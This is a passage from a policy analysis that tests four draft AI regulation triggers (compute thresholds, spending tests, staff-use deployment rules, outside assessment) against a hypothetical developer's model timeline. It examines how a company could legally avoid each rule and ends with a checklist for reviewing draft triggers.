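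Even an experienced agency may seldom use such a clause. The merger rule dates from 1978, and HSF Kramer calls its enforcement "sporadic". Loutinsky describes a US anti-abuse regulation for partnerships that judges and lawyers ignored until it had practically no force. Paragraph 1 of the AI clause would still work even if the agency never won an argument about purpose, because officials would only have to add up the operations.

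## Four draft rules applied to one developer

A hypothetical developer earns $300 million a year and spends $2 billion on AI research, most of it investors' money. On April 1 its staff start using a large new model for ordinary work. Training the model took 7.4 × 10^25 operations, including reinforcement learning. On September 1 the developer offers it to 50 customers as a preview. On December 1 it publicly releases a smaller model, which it distilled from the large one using 3.6 × 10^24 operations. It has no plans to put the large model on general sale.

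Both models are large enough to matter. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment expected more of the major laboratories to pass 10^26 operations soon, but most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 stayed below that figure. Small models can also catch up with larger ones quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out.

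A legislature is considering four rules:

- Rule A puts duties on any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations.
- Rule B requires a safety report when a developer releases a model trained with more than 10^25 operations.
- Rule C requires any company that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research to report every quarter on the models it uses. Each report is due 30 days after the quarter ends.
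- Rule D adds four things to rule C. Thirty days of staff use count as deployment, which makes a full report due. An outside assessor must check a model before anyone outside the company can use it. A distilled model's compute includes the compute of the model it came from. An anti-avoidance clause adds up the figures of affiliates and disregards sham arrangements. The 30-day rule and the outside check cover only models above 10^25 operations.

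Rule A uses the American threshold. Rule B uses the European one but is simpler than the EU's AI Act, which also requires early notice to the Commission. Rule C uses Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test. Rule D combines mechanisms from the earlier sections, and no legislature has enacted it.

### When each duty first applies

| Rule | Large model: first duty | Days after staff use began | Distilled model: first duty |
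|---|---|---|---|
| A | Never | None | Never |
| B, if the preview counts as a release | September 1 | 153 | Never |
| B, if the preview does not count | Never | None | Never |
| C | Report for the quarter ending June 30, due July 30 | 90, or 120 with filing time | Report for the quarter ending December 31 at the latest, due January 30 |
| D | Full report on May 1, then an outside check before September 1 | 30 | Outside check before December 1 |

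Rule A does not cover the developer, and neither would the July text of the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, praises that bill for closing the "Ilya loophole", which let a laboratory with plenty of capital and no revenue train frontier models without any regulatory obligations. The developer meets both of the bill's financial criteria for a large developer. But those criteria apply only to a company that has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations, and this developer's model is 26% below that threshold.

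The Secretary of Commerce also could not use the bill's emergency power to suspend this developer's model, however dangerous it turned out to be, because that power covers only frontier models. A suspension lasts 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a final one, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

Under rule B, the outcome for the preview depends on whether it counts as a release. The developer will argue that its 50 customers are evaluating the model, because SB 53 and the U.S. House of Representatives bill both exclude access given mainly for that purpose. But if each customer pays $100,000 a month, the preview brings in $60 million a year, a fifth of the developer's present revenue, and is hard to describe as testing. A regulator would probably win that argument, but only after staff had used the model for five months. The distilled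 model falls below 10^25 operations unless the rule also counts the compute used to generate its training text. If that compute is counted, the figures used earlier imply that the distilled model would cross the threshold if the large model had written a little over half of that text.

April 1 is nearly the worst starting date for a regulator relying on rule C. If staff had begun on June 29, the quarter would have ended the next day. Rule C is also weak on public releases, because the report on the distilled model could arrive 60 days after the model's release.

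Under Rule D, the regulator receives a report on the large model after 30 days, and both models must pass an outside check before customers get them. The distilled model's combined count is 7.76 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold. If the check takes two weeks, the preview starts on time as long as the developer applies by August 18. Waiting until September 1 to apply would lose the developer about $2.3 million in sales.

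### Who would carry out the check

That two-week estimate assumes the assessor has enough staff. Anthropic's proposed federal framework would require an evaluation before release by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that CAISI could not block a release and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. The institute thinks government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are roughly five frontier laboratories to cover.

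*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three stronger bills now before Congress, which would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. Another, a revised FRONTIER Act, would leave stronger state laws in place, unlike the July text.

Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, says the administration regularly prevents frontier releases "based on unspecified criteria". The hypothetical developer's release might therefore already be blocked under criteria it cannot find out in advance. Assessors may also be busy, because a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers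 to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

A drafter has to decide what happens when an assessor runs late. The law could let the developer go ahead with a preview, since the developer can withdraw access if the assessor later finds a problem. The law should make the developer wait before publishing weights.

### How the developer could respond

Suppose the developer's lawyers now look for ways around the rules. The table leaves out rule A, which gives them nothing to avoid.

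| Response | Rule B | Rule C | Rule D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the research among three affiliates | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Extend the preview indefinitely | Fails, unless a preview counts as a release | Holds | Holds |
| Pause the model on reporting dates | Holds | Fails if reports cover only the last day | Holds if the 30 days need not be consecutive |
| Train an equally capable model with an eighth of the compute | Fails | Holds | Quarterly reports hold; the 30-day rule and outside check fail |

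If the developer split into three affiliates spending about $667 million each, all three would fall below rule C's threshold, and the split would cost little beyond legal fees. Rule D would still apply because it adds the affiliates' spending together, though work moved to an unrelated partner would be harder to catch.

The developer could also fall below rule C's threshold by changing how it accounts for its spending. If $1.5 billion of this year's $2 billion went on chips, spreading that cost over five years would cut its recorded research spending for the year to $800 million. The July House text prevents this by counting amounts paid or incurred, however the company records them for accounting or tax purposes. Rule C should copy that definition, which would then also apply to rule D.

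**Extending the preview.** If a preview doesn't count as a release, the developer can keep charging its 50 customers for years without owing a report under rule B. Rule C requires reports throughout, and rule D requires a check before the first customer gets access. But the developer might add tools to the model after the check, or adapt it into several versions. Kwon and Casper note that one assessed internal system can produce many variants that develop separately. The House bill treats a new feature or fine-tuning option as a substantial modification if it requires a new risk assessment. Without similar wording in rule D, the developer could check the model once in August and add to it for a year without another check.

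**Moving work away from reporting dates.** The developer could switch the model off on June 30 and back on the next morning. If the report covers only models running on the last day of the quarter, doing this every quarter would keep the model out of every report, and the developer would lose only four days' use a year. The report should therefore cover the whole quarter. Rule D has a similar weakness if its 30 days must be consecutive, because switching the model off for one day every four weeks would keep the count below 30. The law should count total days of use instead.

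**Training more efficiently.** An eightfold cut in training compute would bring the large model down to 9.25 × 10^24 operations, below rule B's threshold. At the sixfold yearly rate, ordinary progress would have the same effect in a little over 13 months. Rule C would still apply, since the developer would probably use the saved compute for other research.

If the developer used a more efficient method, the large model would no longer need a check under rule D, but the distilled model would, even though it is weaker, because its combined count would be 1.285 × 10^25. The anti-avoidance clause shouldn't change this, since a method that really uses less compute is not a sham.

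Officials could respond by examining how developers count their compute, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such audits could burden everyone without making AI safer. A better response would be to let the regulator designate a model based on the capability scores in the quarterly reports. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute, capability and risk thresholds have different functions and cannot replace one another. Rule D could follow this by using spending to decide who reports and capability to decide which models need a check.

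Rule D is the strongest of the four, but it needs assessors that a new agency may not have. If the agency lacks them, the legislature could start with rule C, amended to combine affiliates, count actual spending and cover the whole quarter. Rule C would still need a separate gate for publishing weights.

### A developer that spends $400 million

Now suppose the developer spends $400 million a year on research, with the same revenue, models and dates. Rule A still never applies. Rule B, the release rule, still applies on September 1 or never. Rule C doesn't apply because the company spends less than $1 billion, so none of rule D's additions apply either. Rule B is now the only rule that might cover the model, although it worked poorly for the larger developer.

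The exemption does save the company money. Quarterly visits by outside specialists would cost a little over $1 million a year for a single question, which is about 0.3% of its research budget and 0.05% of the larger developer's. Representative Scott Franklin defends the FRONTIER Act on these grounds in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, saying it focuses on a handful of companies, "not the startups and innovators driving America's AI ecosystem".

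But the model is the same. At the prices used earlier, 7.4 × 10^25 operations cost about $103 million, roughly a quarter of this company's yearly research budget. If staff use of the model is dangerous at the larger developer, it is probably at least as dangerous at this one, which may have fewer people working on security.

The July House text would treat this company's spending differently from rule C, although both use a figure of $1 billion. The bill adds up spending over 36 months, so $400 million a year comes to $1.2 billion and meets the spending test. That test is equivalent to about $333 million a year, a third of the level in rule C. The bill would still not cover the company because of the compute threshold.

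A legislator could cover the smaller developer without imposing all of rule D's duties on it. The law could require a short confidential notice when staff start using a model above 10^25 operations. The notice would take little work, and officials would learn from it that the model exists. The outside check could then apply only to models that the regulator designates and to any published weights.

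### A checklist for reviewing a draft trigger

A reviewer can begin by inventing a company and writing out its calendar, as above, and then ask:

1. Which harm is the duty meant to prevent, and could it happen before the trigger? If staff use alone could cause it, a duty at release comes too late.
2. What does the trigger measure in place of that harm? Bommasani and colleagues describe a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. Check that the compromise still makes sense for this year's models.
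3. Who chooses the date? If the developer does, list everything it can do with the model while it waits.
4. Could the developer get the same benefit from staff use, a long preview, a distilled version or a partner's model?
5. Whose compute and spending count, and over what period? Check affiliates, accounting choices and whether a dollar figure covers one year or three.
6. Can a developer tell before training whether the rule will cover it, and can an outsider check?
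7. Does each report cover the whole period or only the last day? Does a count of days continue after a pause or a new version?
8. If the developer needs permission, who gives it, on what criteria and by when? What happens if the decision is late?
9. Can officials lower the threshold as well as raise it, and how soon would a change take effect? Under the July House text, which allows only increases, a change takes at least 180 days. At the sixfold rate, methods improve about 2.4-fold in that time.
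10. Can officials designate a dangerous model that falls below every threshold?
11. Does breaking the rule cost more than following it? A single $1 million fine equals six days of the hypothetical preview's revenue. The July House text allows up to $1 million for each day a violation continues.
12. Which harmless companies would the draft cover, and what would it cost them?
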